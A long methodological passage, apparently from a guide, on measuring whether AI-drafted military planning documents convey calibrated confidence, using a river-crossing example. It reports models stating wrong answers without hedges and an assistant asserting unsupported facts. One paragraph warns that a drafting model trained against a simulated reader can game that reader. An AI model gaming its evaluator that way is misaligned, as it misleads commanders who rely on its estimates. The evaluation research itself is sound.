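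Tao and colleagues built a larger set of ratings in 2025. Four language models wrote answers to 200 trivia questions at five levels of confidence, and online workers rated 10,000 of these sentences from 0 to 100 for how confident they sounded. The researchers discarded about three-quarters of the 50,000 ratings, mostly for being too far from the average for their level, and kept 1,622 sentences. Only 64 of these are in the high-confidence group, where most staff prose would fall. The filtering also hides genuine disagreement among raters. The researchers note that "I believe the answer is apple" could reasonably mean 30% or 70%.

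A small scorer trained on leftover ratings from the same survey had a root-mean-square error of about 7 points out of 100. GPT-5's error was about 14 points with a simple prompt and 17 with the claim-extracting prompt. The small scorer had the advantage of training on the same kind of sentence it was tested on, so it might not beat a judge model on a logistics estimate.

Judge models need no training data and can follow instructions such as "don't score orders". But vendors withdraw them. Gani and colleagues had to validate a new judge because the vendor was retiring the one used in earlier work. A judge model is still the practical starting point for staff documents, since none of these rating sets contains any. The evaluator should have people rate a few hundred staff sentences and check the judge against their ratings. The same ratings could later train a cheaper scorer. A word list is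 still useful for the narrower job of finding hedges that appear in the source reports but not in the draft.

### What a plain sentence should score

Most sentences in a staff draft are unhedged, so the score given to unhedged sentences largely determines the result. Gani and colleagues' prompt includes a sample rating of 1.0 for "The answer is 100". Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, likewise told their judge models to score unhedged sentences "towards 100".

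People seem to read a plain statement as less than certain, whereas the judges' convention scores it at 1.0. Tao and colleagues report that five raters gave a plain statement that two people first met in South Carolina ratings of 70 to 85, with an average of 78. A sentence beginning "I'm positive that" averaged 90. These are single examples, so 0.78 is only a rough guide, but the difference between 0.78 and 1.0 is large enough to change a verdict. If the evidence supports a claim at 0.70, a plain statement of it is overconfident by 0.30 on the judges' convention and by 0.08 on the raters'.

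The human figure is the better choice in principle, because the aim is to estimate what a reader takes from the text. Evaluators should ask officers to rate a set of plain staff sentences and use the average rating. Until they have that average, they should report the gap under both conventions.

### How closely judge models match people

Gani and colleagues compared their judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, with human ratings using the Pearson correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores lie on a straight rising line and 0 when they have no linear relationship. The correlation was 0.884 on 300 short texts that each contained a known hedge, and 0.629 on 759 longer texts. The typical error on the 0-to-1 scale was about 0.14 for the short texts and 0.19 for the long ones.

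The setup can affect results as much as the choice of model. A smaller version, Flash-Lite, reached 0.436 on the short texts when it scored them one at a time, but 0.827 in batches of 20. An evaluator should validate the exact model, prompt and batch size they will use to score the documents.

The long texts came from the 2024 dataset, in which an individual coder's ratings correlated at about 0.7 with the average of all coders. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) treats agreement among people as the practical limit on how well an automated scorer can do on subjective scales. By that standard 0.629 is quite good, and much of the gap between it and a perfect correlation comes from people disagreeing about how assertive a long text sounds. But the correlation is still too weak to rank two paragraphs whose scores differ by 0.05.

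A judge can also have a constant error despite a high correlation. If it scored every sentence 0.2 too high, its scores could still correlate perfectly with human scores, but it would add 0.2 of false overconfidence to every document. The evaluator should report the average signed difference between judge and human scores separately for each drafting model. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, the gap between judge and human ratings was 0.33 points for work produced with GPT models and 0.15 for work produced with Claude models. The difference could be chance (p = 0.07), but a judge bias that varies by drafting model would distort a comparison between vendors.

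Scorers are also better at separating hedged texts from assertive ones than at ranking texts within either group. Ghafouri and colleagues compared their trained scorer's ratings with those of 467 members of the American public. The rank correlation was 0.593 overall, but 0.372 among highly assertive texts and 0.048 among the least assertive. Correlations usually fall when the texts are similar, so the lower figures don't necessarily mean that the scorer is useless within these groups. Still, small differences in score between assertive sentences deserve little weight, and a staff draft may consist almost entirely of such sentences.

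### Whether hedges keep their meaning

A language model might use "probably" differently from people but still consistently, in which case an evaluator could learn what the word means for that model. Liu and Cohan tested this with 13 models and 11 sets of questions in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (May 2026). To estimate a model's internal confidence in a sentence, they had it answer the same question repeatedly and counted how many of the new answers contradicted the sentence. They then averaged these estimates over all the sentences in which the model used a given hedge.

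For GPT-5, these averages predicted its confidence in new answers from the same question set with a mean error of 0.11. The error rose to 0.26 on other question sets, and it increased for all 13 models. The ranking of hedges from least to most confident looked fairly stable across tasks for most models, partly because Liu and Cohan counted "no hedge" as a hedge. Without it, the average rank correlation between tasks fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B, though the correlation held steady for one small model.

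So whether a model hedges seems to be a more reliable signal than which hedge it chooses. It would also be unwise to apply the probability a model means by "likely" in intelligence summaries to its logistics estimates. The models in this study wrote a few sentences at most and were told to hedge when uncertain, so they may hedge differently in long documents.

Yeh and colleagues, also in May 2026, tried to correct the wording. They represent each hedge as a distribution of the confidence levels readers take it to express, so two hedges with the same average can differ in how much readers agree on them. Their method estimates how confident an answer sounds, adjusts that estimate using a batch of answers whose correctness is known, and looks up hedges whose distributions fit the adjusted estimate. A language model then rewrites the answer with those hedges. This cut calibration error by up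 to 58% on the kind of question used for the adjustment.

The "readers" in that test were the same three small language models that had supplied the readings for the list of hedges. Their scores correlated at 0.845 with the human ratings from 2025, but this overstates their agreement with people because their prompt included reference ratings from that dataset. The rewritten answers still need to be tested on people.

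The correction also worked less well on unfamiliar material. Yeh and colleagues used wording as the confidence signal and tested adjustments on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. An adjustment fitted on TruthfulQA itself cut calibration error by 40%, but one fitted on a general-knowledge exam cut it by only 12%. A staff would need a collection of its own past claims with known outcomes before it could use the method, and few staffs have one.

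### How often wrong answers carry a hedge

Those studies mostly asked models to hedge. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) tested models without such a request. They asked five open-weight models 142 factual questions in May 2026, each once in full and once without a detail needed to answer it. A question about Geronimo, for example, became "Of which tribe was this chief?" When the detail was missing, the models asked for clarification or declined to answer 33.7% of the time. Otherwise they answered, and their error rate rose from 39.1% to 52.0%.

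The wording gave little warning of errors, since 75.3% of wrong answers had no hedge. The share ranged from 60.8% for Gemma 4 31B to 82.5% for Nemotron 3 Super. The models hedged wrong answers about as often on the incomplete questions (27.3%) as on the complete ones (22.3%), and the difference could be due to chance.

Sadi and colleagues use AUROC to measure how well hesitant wording signals a wrong answer. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer is worded more hesitantly than a randomly chosen right one, with a tie counting as half. A score of 1 means that every wrong answer is worded more hesitantly than every right one, while 0.5 is no better than chance and is also what a model would get by hedging everything equally. The result was 0.56. The models hedged more often when they were wrong (24.7% of answers) than when they were right (11.1%), but hedges were so rare that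 about two-thirds of pairs of one wrong and one right answer contain none.

These figures come from two human raters, who sorted the wording into "hedged", "qualified" and "assertive". Their kappa on the answers they both scored was at first only 0.498, but rose to 1.0 after they re-read the definitions and scored the wording again. Perfect agreement about tone suggests that they had started applying a fixed rule, and the rubric did contain one, which counted a plain statement as "qualified", the same level as "likely". That is why only 2.1% of the wrong answers were rated "assertive", so the other 97.9% did not necessarily sound unsure. The 75.3% figure is more reliable because it depends mainly on whether a hedge was present, although "qualified" also covered some weak hedges.

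Raters can also agree because they make the same mistake. In the study by Sadi and colleagues, both raters had marked many requests for clarification as wrong answers, and the team had to correct 247 labels before the analysis.

These percentages should not be used as estimates for military documents. The models were told to answer concisely, which probably discourages hedging, and most responses made essentially one claim, for which the correct answer was known. A running estimate contains dozens of connected claims, and the uncertainty about them may be stated in a separate paragraph on assumptions. The paired design transfers much better. An evaluator can give a model the same planning problem with and without a crucial report, then check whether the wording changes.

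### Scoring the river-crossing draft

Four sentences from the river-crossing draft yield six claims. None of the claims is hedged, so each gets a decisiveness score of 1.00 under the judges' convention or 0.78 under the raters'.

| Sentence | Claim | Reference | Gap at 1.00 | Gap at 0.78 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "One infantry company defends the far bank, and the enemy tank reserve is too far east to intervene." | One company is there | 0.69 | +0.31 | +0.09 |
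| | The reserve cannot intervene | 0.40 | +0.60 | +0.38 |
| "The assault battalions clear the far bank by H+4, and engineers then complete the bridge in six hours." | The bank is clear by H+4 | None | – | – |
| | Building takes no more than six hours | 0.10 | +0.90 | +0.68 |
| "If artillery damages the bridge, engineers will replace the damaged sections from stocks at the site." | The site has enough spare sections | None | – | – |
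| "The brigade will secure the crossing by H+12." | The crossing is secure by H+12 | 0.70 | +0.30 | +0.08 |

The reference values reflect a careful reading of the evidence the model had. The drone crew said "probably", which one of the prompts tested by Gani and colleagues equates with 0.69. The value for the whole crossing, 0.70, comes from the earlier comparison of standards. The other two are invented but follow from the evidence that the reserve has had two days to move and that the bridging company's best recent time is six hours.

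The average gap over the four claims with a reference is 0.53 under the judges' convention and 0.31 under the raters'. Under both, the bridging time has the largest gap and the enemy reserve the second largest. The wording doesn't affect this order because every claim is worded with equal certainty. If the draft had kept the drone crew's "probably", the gap for the first claim would have disappeared.

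The remaining two claims have no reference because the brigade's evidence contains nothing about the speed of the assault or the stock of spare sections. The evaluator should leave them out of the average but still report that two of the six claims had no support. Otherwise, replacing weakly supported claims with unsupported ones could improve a draft's score.

Some of the measured confidence comes from military style. Suppose a plans officer says, "I think we can have the crossing secure by H+12, as long as the bridge goes up on time." In an order, the same officer, no more confident than before, would write "Brigade secures crossing no later than H+12." This drops both the "I think" and the condition about the bridge. One example in the claim-extracting prompt scores an "I think" sentence at 0.8, so the change of format adds 0.2 under the judges' convention.

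The tool at Fort Polk did this kind of conversion when it turned a transcript of the plans officer's twenty-minute talk into a brigade order in doctrinal format. The captains who described the tool for Modern War Institute praise it for preserving what the staff had said, but they don't compare the hedges in the talk with those in the order. Unhedged wording suits an order but can mislead if it carries over into an estimate or a recommendation.

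An evaluator could measure the effect of style by giving the model two versions of the evidence, one in which scouts have confirmed a single company on the far bank and one in which a drone crew reports that there is "probably" one. If both drafts say "One infantry company defends the far bank", the wording doesn't reflect the difference in certainty. Experienced officers should also write drafts from both versions. If they drop the "probably" too, the model is following a convention of staff writing, and commanders who know the convention may already allow for it.

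## Measuring what readers conclude from a document

Scoring sentences cannot show whether commanders allow for the flat style of staff writing. An evaluator can instead give people the document, ask them for probabilities on questions it bears on, and score their answers. The evaluator treats those answers as the probabilities the document implies. This method also picks up influences that a sentence score misses, such as a long explanation or a hedge three paragraphs away. It costs more, and the evaluator has to separate the document's effect from the readers' own habits.

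### From document to forecast

Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, gave the idea a formal definition. They call a language model linguistically calibrated if people who read its documents go on to make calibrated forecasts. The definition follows a document from request to score:

1. Someone asks the model for a document, such as an estimate for a river crossing.
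2. The model writes it.
3. A reader later faces a question the document bears on, such as whether the crossing will be secure by H+12.
4. The reader gives each possible answer a probability, say 0.90 for "secure" and 0.10 for "not secure".
5. The answer becomes known, and a scoring rule turns the forecast and the answer into a number.

If *x* is the question, *z* the document and *f*(*x*, *z*) the reader's probability for an event, the readers' forecasts are calibrated when

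Pr(event happens | *f*(*x*, *z*) = *p*) = *p*, for every *p*

Readers decide for themselves what "probably" means and which claim a hedge applies to, so the evaluator doesn't have to. But the result holds only for the readers tested. An engineer may discount "engineers complete the bridge in six hours" while an infantry officer takes it at face value, so the same draft can be calibrated for the engineer and overconfident for the officer.

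The scoring rule has to be *strictly proper*, which means that forecasters get their best expected score only by stating the probability they believe. Absolute error is not strictly proper. A reader who believes 0.60 has an expected error of 0.48 when reporting 0.60 but only 0.40 when reporting 1, so the rule would reward overconfidence. Under the Brier score, where lower is also better, the same two reports have expected scores of 0.24 and 0.40. Band and colleagues used a logarithmic rule for training but not for testing, because a reader who gives the right answer a probability of zero gets an infinite penalty. Some officers will answer 0% or 100%, so the Brier score is safer for them too.

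Calibrated forecasts matter because they let a reader estimate the likely loss from a decision. Suppose a commander would lose 10 units of value if a crossing failed, and could prevent the failure by moving up a second bridging company, at a loss of 2 units. If the commander believes the crossing has a 0.90 chance of success, the expected loss without the second company is 0.10 × 10 = 1, which is less than 2, so the commander leaves the company where it is. If the chance is 0.60, the expected loss is 0.40 × 10 = 4, and the commander should ask for the second company.

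### The 2024 experiment

Band and colleagues first trained Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, to imitate summaries of its own repeated answers, in which the stated confidence in each claim depended on how often it recurred. They then rewarded the model for paragraphs that led a simulated reader to good forecasts. For comparison, they trained another version for factual accuracy alone. Online workers read both versions' paragraphs on 1,008 trivia questions.

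The readers' preferred answers were right about equally often, 60.1% of the time with the calibrated version and 59.6% with the factual one. Their calibration error was 0.116 with the calibrated version and 0.404 with the factual one. Calibration error is the average absolute difference between mean confidence and the share of correct answers, taken across groups of forecasts with similar confidence.

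The 0.404 is 1 minus 0.596, the overconfidence of readers who treat every paragraph as certain. The researchers had told readers to take the text literally and ignore what they already knew. Raters in the study by Tao and colleagues gave one plain statement an average of only 78 out of 100. Readers with that level of confidence would have been overconfident by about 0.18 here. The experiment is good evidence that readers understand calibrated wording, but it probably exaggerates how much flat wording misleads people reading normally. Many of the model's hedges were also percentages, which are easier to interpret than "likely".

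The benefit shrank on unfamiliar subjects. With simulated readers, the calibrated version's error rose from 0.108 on trivia to 0.213 on science exam questions and 0.342 on biomedical ones, though it stayed well below the factual version's on all three. The prompts were also close to the test questions, because the researchers turned each question into a request for a paragraph about it, whereas a running estimate has to help readers answer questions that nobody had in mind when the staff asked for it.

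In an experiment in *Scoring the Wrong Question* (2026), a model writes a note on a passage before seeing any question, and is told that a future reader will have only the note. It then forecasts whether the reader will answer correctly. The same model serves as the reader, and the four models tested answered between 58% and 71% of 240 questions correctly. An evaluator of staff documents should follow the same order but use a reader that doesn't share the writer's habits.

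### Splitting the Brier score

Suppose readers of several drafts assign a probability of 0.90 to each of 20 claims, and 12 of the claims come true. Their Brier score is 0.33, compared with 0.24 for readers who assign 0.60 to each claim. The excess of 0.09 is again the square of the gap between the assigned probability, 0.90, and the share of claims that came true, 0.60.

An answer of 0.60 for everything is calibrated but gives a commander no help in telling the sound claims from the doubtful ones. The Brier score can be split to show this:

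Brier score = calibration term − resolution + uncertainty

To calculate the parts, the evaluator groups answers that have the same stated probability. The *calibration term* is the squared gap between that probability and the share of claims in the group that came true, averaged over all answers. *Resolution* is the squared gap between each group's share and the overall share, averaged the same way, and higher is better. *Uncertainty* is the overall share multiplied by one minus that share, here 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24, so it depends only on the questions.

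Ten of the 20 claims in the table are well supported, and nine of those come true. The other ten are weakly supported, and three of those come true.

| Readers' answers | Calibration term | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 for every claim | 0.09 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 0.60 for every claim | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 1.00 for well-supported claims, 0.60 for weak ones | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| 0.90 for well-supported claims, 0.30 for weak ones | 0 | 0.09 | 0.15 |

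The readers in the third row are overconfident by 0.20 on average, but they score better than the calibrated readers in the second row because they can tell which claims are weak. Reporting only the total score would hide the overconfidence, and reporting only calibration would favor a draft that hedges everything equally.

Disagreement among readers also adds to the score. If half of them say 1.00 and half say 0.80, their average is still 0.90, but their average individual score on these claims is 0.34 instead of 0.33. The evaluator should therefore score each reader separately and then average the scores, because scoring the group's average answer hides the disagreement. Real answers rarely repeat exactly, so the evaluator has to group similar probabilities, which makes the breakdown of the score approximate.

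### What changes readers' minds

Several experiments have measured readers' confidence in language-model output, though none used a military plan. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues showed 301 people answers from three models, usually with an explanation, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. Readers generally overestimated accuracy when given the models' default explanations. They were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of about 0.59 to 0.60, where 0.5 is chance. The models' internal confidence scored 0.75 to 0.78 on the same questions. Steyvers called these two problems the calibration gap and the discrimination gap in an announcement by UC Irvine (2025).

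Longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. For one model, the median length was 115 words for the long explanations and 34 for the short ones. Across all three models, readers' AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when they saw only the answer and a statement of confidence, a difference too small to show that either format was better. A model could therefore raise the implied probability of a course of action by justifying it at greater length, without making any sentence more decisive.

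The researchers picked questions to cover the full range of model confidence, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. People who expected ordinary performance would look overconfident partly for that reason. The gap in discrimination is harder to attribute to the choice of questions, because readers and models faced the same ones.

Steyvers and colleagues also simulated the effect of matching the wording to the model's confidence, by keeping only the responses where the two agreed. Both gaps narrowed. Participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions got no more accurate, because they knew a claim was doubtful but didn't know enough to correct it. But an officer who learns that a claim about the far bank is doubtful can at least send engineers to check it.

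*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, September 2026) measured how confident a message sounds separately from how much people believe it. In the study's puzzle, a human helper describes a piece, and an AI worker picks one and reports back. The 210 participants read recorded exchanges from the helper's side. For each move, they rated how likely the worker was to have picked the right piece and how confident the worker sounded, then chose what they would do next. Each participant saw one type of message.

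| Message | Sounded confident (0–100) | Judged likely correct (0–100) | Accepted wrong moves | Accepted correct moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic: the worker's original message | 85.5 | 77.6 | 78% | 79% |
| Described: adds a precise description of the piece | 85.7 | 67.3 | 57% | 79% |
| Hedged: adds doubt to some of the wrong moves | 58.5 | 56.1 | 36% | 74% |
| Self-hedged: adds doubt where the model was uncertain | 56.6 | 61.5 | 50% | 60% |
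| Generic, with the worker's board visible | 83.3 | 53.7 | 30% | 65% |

The worker was right on only about 36% of the moves, so people who saw the generic messages were overconfident by roughly 40 points. Although the message sounded just as sure with the precise description, their belief fell by about 10 points because they could compare the piece with what the helper had asked for. Seeing the board cut it by 24 points. A scorer looking only at decisiveness would have rated these three conditions almost the same. For staff documents, this suggests that printing the drone crew's report beside the claim about the far bank might lower readers' confidence even if the claim itself were still stated without hedging.

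Hedges helped most when they were placed correctly. In the "hedged" condition, Poelitz and colleagues used the answer key to put hedges only on wrong moves, which no deployed system could do. In the "self-hedged" condition, the same wording appeared wherever the model's own uncertainty was high. The messages in the two conditions sounded about equally unsure, but people's acceptance of correct and wrong moves differed by 37 percentage points in the hedged condition and 10 in the self-hedged one. When the model hedged a correct move, acceptance was 49%, compared with 87% for the same moves unhedged, though this comparison rests on only 13 moves. In terms of the Brier split, the misplaced hedges lowered average confidence but added little resolution.

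*Evaluating an LLM-based Course-of-Action-Analysis assistant for simulated tactical decision-making* (Price, Coutino and colleagues, 2025) is the closest study to military planning, but it measured task performance rather than what readers concluded from the text. Ten CAE employees with no military experience protected a sensitive site in the CAE GESI simulation, with and without advice from an assistant connected to it. When threats came quickly, they investigated 84% of them unaided and 67% with the assistant, though the share they resolved hardly changed. They spent about a fifth of their time looking at the assistant's text, so distraction is a more likely cause of the drop in investigations than misplaced belief in its advice.

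The assistant did make unsupported claims in plain, confident sentences. For example, it confirmed that more armed units were available when the scenario had only one. But Price and colleagues asked for ratings of trust in the system, which fell from 70.0 to 52.5 as the task got busier. A trust rating cannot be subtracted from a success rate, so the study does not measure overconfidence. Asking after each suggestion how likely it was to work would have supplied the missing half of that measure.

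Studies also need to record what readers decide, because decisions can differ from beliefs. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) treats trust as an attitude and overreliance as an act, such as accepting a wrong output. Time pressure or workload can lead people to act on advice they doubt. An officer might give the crossing a 0.60 chance of success and still approve the plan because there is no time to write another.

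### The overconfidence readers already have

Officers can be overconfident before they read a document. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) analysed 63,130 judgments by 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. The officials were attending advanced courses at four defence colleges and schools. Each official read 30 to 40 statements and estimated the chance that each one was true. One statement concerned whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined.

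Statements they gave a 90% chance were true 57% of the time. A randomly chosen group answered in words instead of numbers, and statements they called "almost certain" were true 68% of the time. The average Brier score was 0.280, worse than the 0.250 they would have scored by answering 50% to everything. They had some sense of which statements were more likely to be true, but their overconfidence worsened their score by more than this knowledge improved it.

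These were quick survey answers, and officials presumably take more care over real decisions. The bias also isn't universal. Friedman cites an earlier study by David Mandel and Alan Barnes in which 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts were too cautious. An evaluator therefore can't subtract 33 points from every officer's answer and attribute the rest to the document. The evaluator has to measure the bias in the same officers, on the same questions.

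A control group does this. Suppose officers who see only the source reports give the crossing an average chance of 0.75, officers who see the draft give it 0.90, and the reference is 0.60. The total overconfidence of 0.30 splits in two:

(0.90 − 0.75) + (0.75 − 0.60) = 0.15 + 0.15

The draft accounts for 0.15 of the officers' overconfidence. The other 0.15 was present without the draft, and comes from the officers' own habits or from reports that misled them. Without the control group, the evaluator would have attributed the full 0.30 to the draft.

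### A protocol for planning documents

The following procedure combines these designs. Nobody appears to have tried it on staff documents.

The evaluator writes the questions before the model produces any text and doesn't show them to the model. Each question needs a deadline and a definition of success, as in "If the brigade follows this plan, will tanks be across and the bridge free of direct fire by H+12?" Questions written afterwards tend to follow the draft's claims and so leave out whatever the draft leaves out. Readers often fail to notice missing possibilities, so these need a separate test.

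Half the officers should get each question in reverse, asking whether the brigade will *fail* to meet the deadline. Friedman gave each official one of two opposite statements, and the average probabilities they assigned to the two added up to 110% instead of 100%. If every question asks about success, this upward bias will look like optimism in the draft.

*Choose officers who have not seen the scenario*, and assign them to groups at random. All of them receive the same bare outline of the plan, since nobody can judge a plan's chances without knowing what it is. The groups then differ in what else they read:

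- the source packet, containing the reports the model worked from
- the model's draft
- a reworded draft, in which an officer has restored the doubts and conditions found in the packet

The reworded version should keep the same facts, order and approximate length, because length alone can raise readers' confidence. If its readers put the probability at 0.80, 0.10 of the draft's 0.15 overconfidence comes from wording. The remaining 0.05 comes from something else, such as which facts the model selected or how it arranged them.

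Extra confidence is sometimes justified. A draft may contain a calculation that the packet readers had no time to do, and the crossing may be safer than it appears from the raw reports. The evaluator should give all groups enough time and compare their Brier scores over many questions. If the draft's readers are more confident and score better, mainly through higher resolution, the draft has improved their judgment.

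The study should ask officers for both a probability and a decision. They should choose the decision from a fixed list, such as approving the plan, approving it once engineers have checked the far bank, asking for a second bridging company, or sending the plan back. A separate question about how sure the document sounds would show whether officers already discount the style of staff writing. For example, they are discounting it if they say the draft sounds 95% sure that the crossing will succeed but put the probability at 75% themselves.

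Being asked for a number may itself make officers more careful, so a few of them should make the decision without giving one. Nobody should get a warning about overconfidence beforehand, because that could have the same effect. In Friedman's study, officials who spent about two minutes reading about earlier participants' overconfidence averaged a Brier score of 0.274, compared with 0.291 for those who did not (lower is better).

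The number of officers limits what the comparison can detect. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 0.20, the 95% interval for the difference between two groups of 20 is about

± 1.96 × 0.20 × √(2/20) = ± 0.12

With 50 officers in each group, the margin of error is about ± 0.08. Twenty per group would be barely enough to detect the draft's effect of 0.15, and too few to detect the 0.10 due to wording. Those officers would also be judging a single draft, which may be unusual. With three scenarios, each officer can read the packet for one, the draft for another and the reworded version for the third, with the assignments rotated across officers. This triples the number of answers without anyone seeing the same scenario twice. Steyvers and colleagues used a similar rotation when they varied explanation style.

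Members of the public could help pilot the questions. Friedman found that 775 online respondents were about as overconfident as the officials who took the same survey. But members of the public would be poor substitutes for military readers in the main test, because they do not know that "will" in a military document can be an order.

### Replacing officers with simulated readers

Officers have little time to read drafts, but a language model can read thousands overnight. Band and colleagues used Claude 2 as a simulated reader and got overall results close to those from human readers. The calibrated version's calibration error was 0.108 with simulated readers and 0.116 with human readers, though the simulated test covered many more questions.

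Agreement on individual paragraphs was weaker. On text from the calibrated version, the correlation between two people's confidence ratings was 0.886, measured on about 50 examples, but between people and Claude it was 0.626. Even that may overstate the agreement, because the researchers had dropped five of their fifteen annotators after those annotators' agreement with Claude fell sharply. On the factual version's flat text, the correlation between people and Claude was 0.993, but both rated nearly everything as certain, so this is weak evidence of how they would rate a doubtful passage.

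A simulated reader may therefore be good enough to compare two drafting models over hundreds of documents and still be unreliable about any one of them. Before relying on it, the evaluator should have officers and the simulated reader answer the same questions about a few dozen documents, in all three versions. The most useful check is whether the simulated reader reproduces the differences between versions. Suppose officers give the packet 0.75 and the draft 0.90. A simulated reader that gives 0.82 and 0.97 is too high by 0.07, which the evaluator can correct, but it shows the same 0.15 increase from packet to draft. One that gives 0.90 to both matches the officers on the draft but misses that increase, so it can't be used to measure the draft's effect.

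Fifty runs of one model share the same tendencies, so their spread will usually understate how much officers disagree. The evaluator should therefore estimate uncertainty from the human sample rather than count the runs as fifty separate readers. The simulated reader should come from a different model family than the drafter, and the evaluator should check it again whenever its vendor updates it.

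The risk grows if a developer trains the drafting model using the simulated reader's responses, because the model can learn phrases that lower that reader's confidence without changing a commander's. Band and colleagues trained their model with one simulated reader and then tested it with people. A staff tool trained this way needs the same final test, with officers reading drafts not used in training.

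## Finding missing branches and other omissions

Suppose a staff officer revises the river-crossing draft to cover three possible enemy responses: the tank reserve attacks the crossing, artillery damages the bridge, or the company on the far bank holds its positions. The draft explains what the brigade would do in each case. It never claims that these are the enemy's only options, so someone scoring it sentence by sentence would find nothing overstated. But working out what the enemy might do is part of the staff's job, so a commander can reasonably assume that the staff would have included any other serious possibility it saw, and the list therefore implies that no other response matters much.

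In experiments, readers have corrected for only part of what a list left out, even though they could remind themselves that lists are rarely complete.

### Experiments with incomplete lists

A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the ways something can fail into branches. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes a 1978 experiment that used one to test whether people notice what a list leaves out. The researchers gave students a chart of the reasons a car might fail to start. The full chart had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition, engine and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems". Two shorter charts each lacked three of the named branches. The students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures came from each branch on their chart. In the instructions, the researchers warned all the students that the named categories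 "probably don't cover all possibilities".

Students with the full chart assigned a total of 0.390 to the starting system, ignition and mischief, and 0.078 to other problems. Students whose chart lacked those three branches should therefore have assigned 0.468 to other problems, but they assigned only 0.140.

| Group | People | Given to "all other problems" | Correct share, from the full chart |
|---|---|---|---|
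| Students, full chart | 93 | 0.078 | – |
| Students, no starting system, ignition or mischief | 29 | 0.140 | 0.468 |
| Students, no battery, fuel system or engine | 26 | 0.227 | 0.611 |
| Mechanics, full chart | 13 | 0.060 | – |
| Mechanics, no starting system, ignition or mischief | 16 | 0.215 | 0.441 |

Only about a sixth of the missing 0.390 went to the "other" branch. The rest went to the causes the students could still see, which raised the battery's share from 0.264 to 0.432. In a follow-up study, people given a shortened chart also judged a car less likely to fail to start. This result matters most for a military plan because it suggests that leaving out a danger can lower a reader's estimate of the total danger.

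The mechanics had about 15 years' experience on average. Slovic and colleagues describe them as almost as insensitive to the omissions as the students, but the mechanics' results look somewhat better than that. They assigned about 41% of the missing share to "other problems", compared with 16% for students who saw the same chart, though both groups were small. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* likewise reports that people who knew more about a subject were less biased but still failed to adjust fully. Officers will probably do better than students on an incomplete plan, but still not well enough.

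Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for the error: that the missing causes don't come to mind, that people are unsure which category a cause belongs to, and that readers trust whoever drew the chart to have included everything important. They traced the error mainly to causes not coming to mind, with unclear categories adding to it in some cases, and found that none of it came from trust in the chart.

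So a list can mislead readers who never consciously conclude that it is complete. Commanders may trust their staff more than students trust a diagram, which would strengthen the effect. Adding "this list is not exhaustive" is unlikely to fix the problem, since the students in 1978 had such a warning.

### Support theory

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, offered a general explanation. In their theory, people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description calls up a certain amount of support, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems. When someone judges whether *A* or *B* will happen, and exactly one of them must, the judged probability of *A* is

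*P*(*A*, *B*) = *s*(*A*) / (*s*(*A*) + *s*(*B*))

where *s* is the support for each description. Spelling out the possibilities inside a description, which Tversky and Koehler call unpacking, generally increases its support.

Suppose "the crossing succeeds" has a support of 6 and "something stops it" has a support of 2. The judged chance of success is 6 / 8 = 0.75. If the facts stay the same but the document instead says "the reserve attacks, the far bank is too soft, the river floods or something else stops it", the support for failure might rise to 4, and the judged chance of success would fall to 6 / 10 = 0.60.

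In *Probability Judgment in Medicine* (Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues, 1995), 59 hospital doctors at Stanford behaved as the theory predicts. They read a short description of a woman with abdominal pain. Half of them divided 100% among two named diagnoses and "none of the above", and the other half had three more diagnoses on their list. Doctors with the short list gave 50% to "none of the above". Those with the long list gave the same possibilities, now split into the three added diagnoses and "none of the above", a total of 69%. The average probability of gastroenteritis, which was on both lists, was 31% with the short list and 16% with the long one.

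The wording also changed decisions. In another experiment by Redelmeier and colleagues, 148 medical students read the same facts about a patient with a fever and headache. Among students whose version mentioned only sinusitis as a possible diagnosis, 20% recommended a brain scan, compared with 32% of those whose version also named four more serious conditions. By analogy, a commander might send engineers to check the far bank only if the plan mentions soft ground.

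Evaluators also have to guard against this effect when they collect probabilities. Redelmeier and colleagues asked 52 expert physicians about a heart attack patient's survival, and each physician estimated the probability of only one of four possible outcomes. The average estimates for the four outcomes added up to 164%. If evaluators ask a different expert about each enemy response, the total may also be far more than 100%, so every expert should divide 100% across all the listed responses.

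### The omitted share

The same idea gives a measure of missing branches. Experts build a reference set of possible developments and give each a probability. The *omitted share* is the total probability of the developments that the plan never treats:

Omitted share = Σ *p*ᵢ × (1 − *c*ᵢ)

Here *p*ᵢ is the probability of development *i*, and *c*ᵢ is 1 if the plan treats it and 0 if it doesn't. For the revised river-crossing draft, experts might produce this set:

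| Main enemy response before H+12 | Probability | Treated? | Loss if the brigade is unprepared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tank reserve attacks the crossing | 0.40 | Yes | 10 |
| Artillery damages the bridge | 0.25 | Yes | 10 |
| Company holds its positions | 0.15 | Yes | 4 |
| Company withdraws through a minefield | 0.12 | No | 10 |
| Enemy opens a dam upstream | 0.08 | No | 100 |

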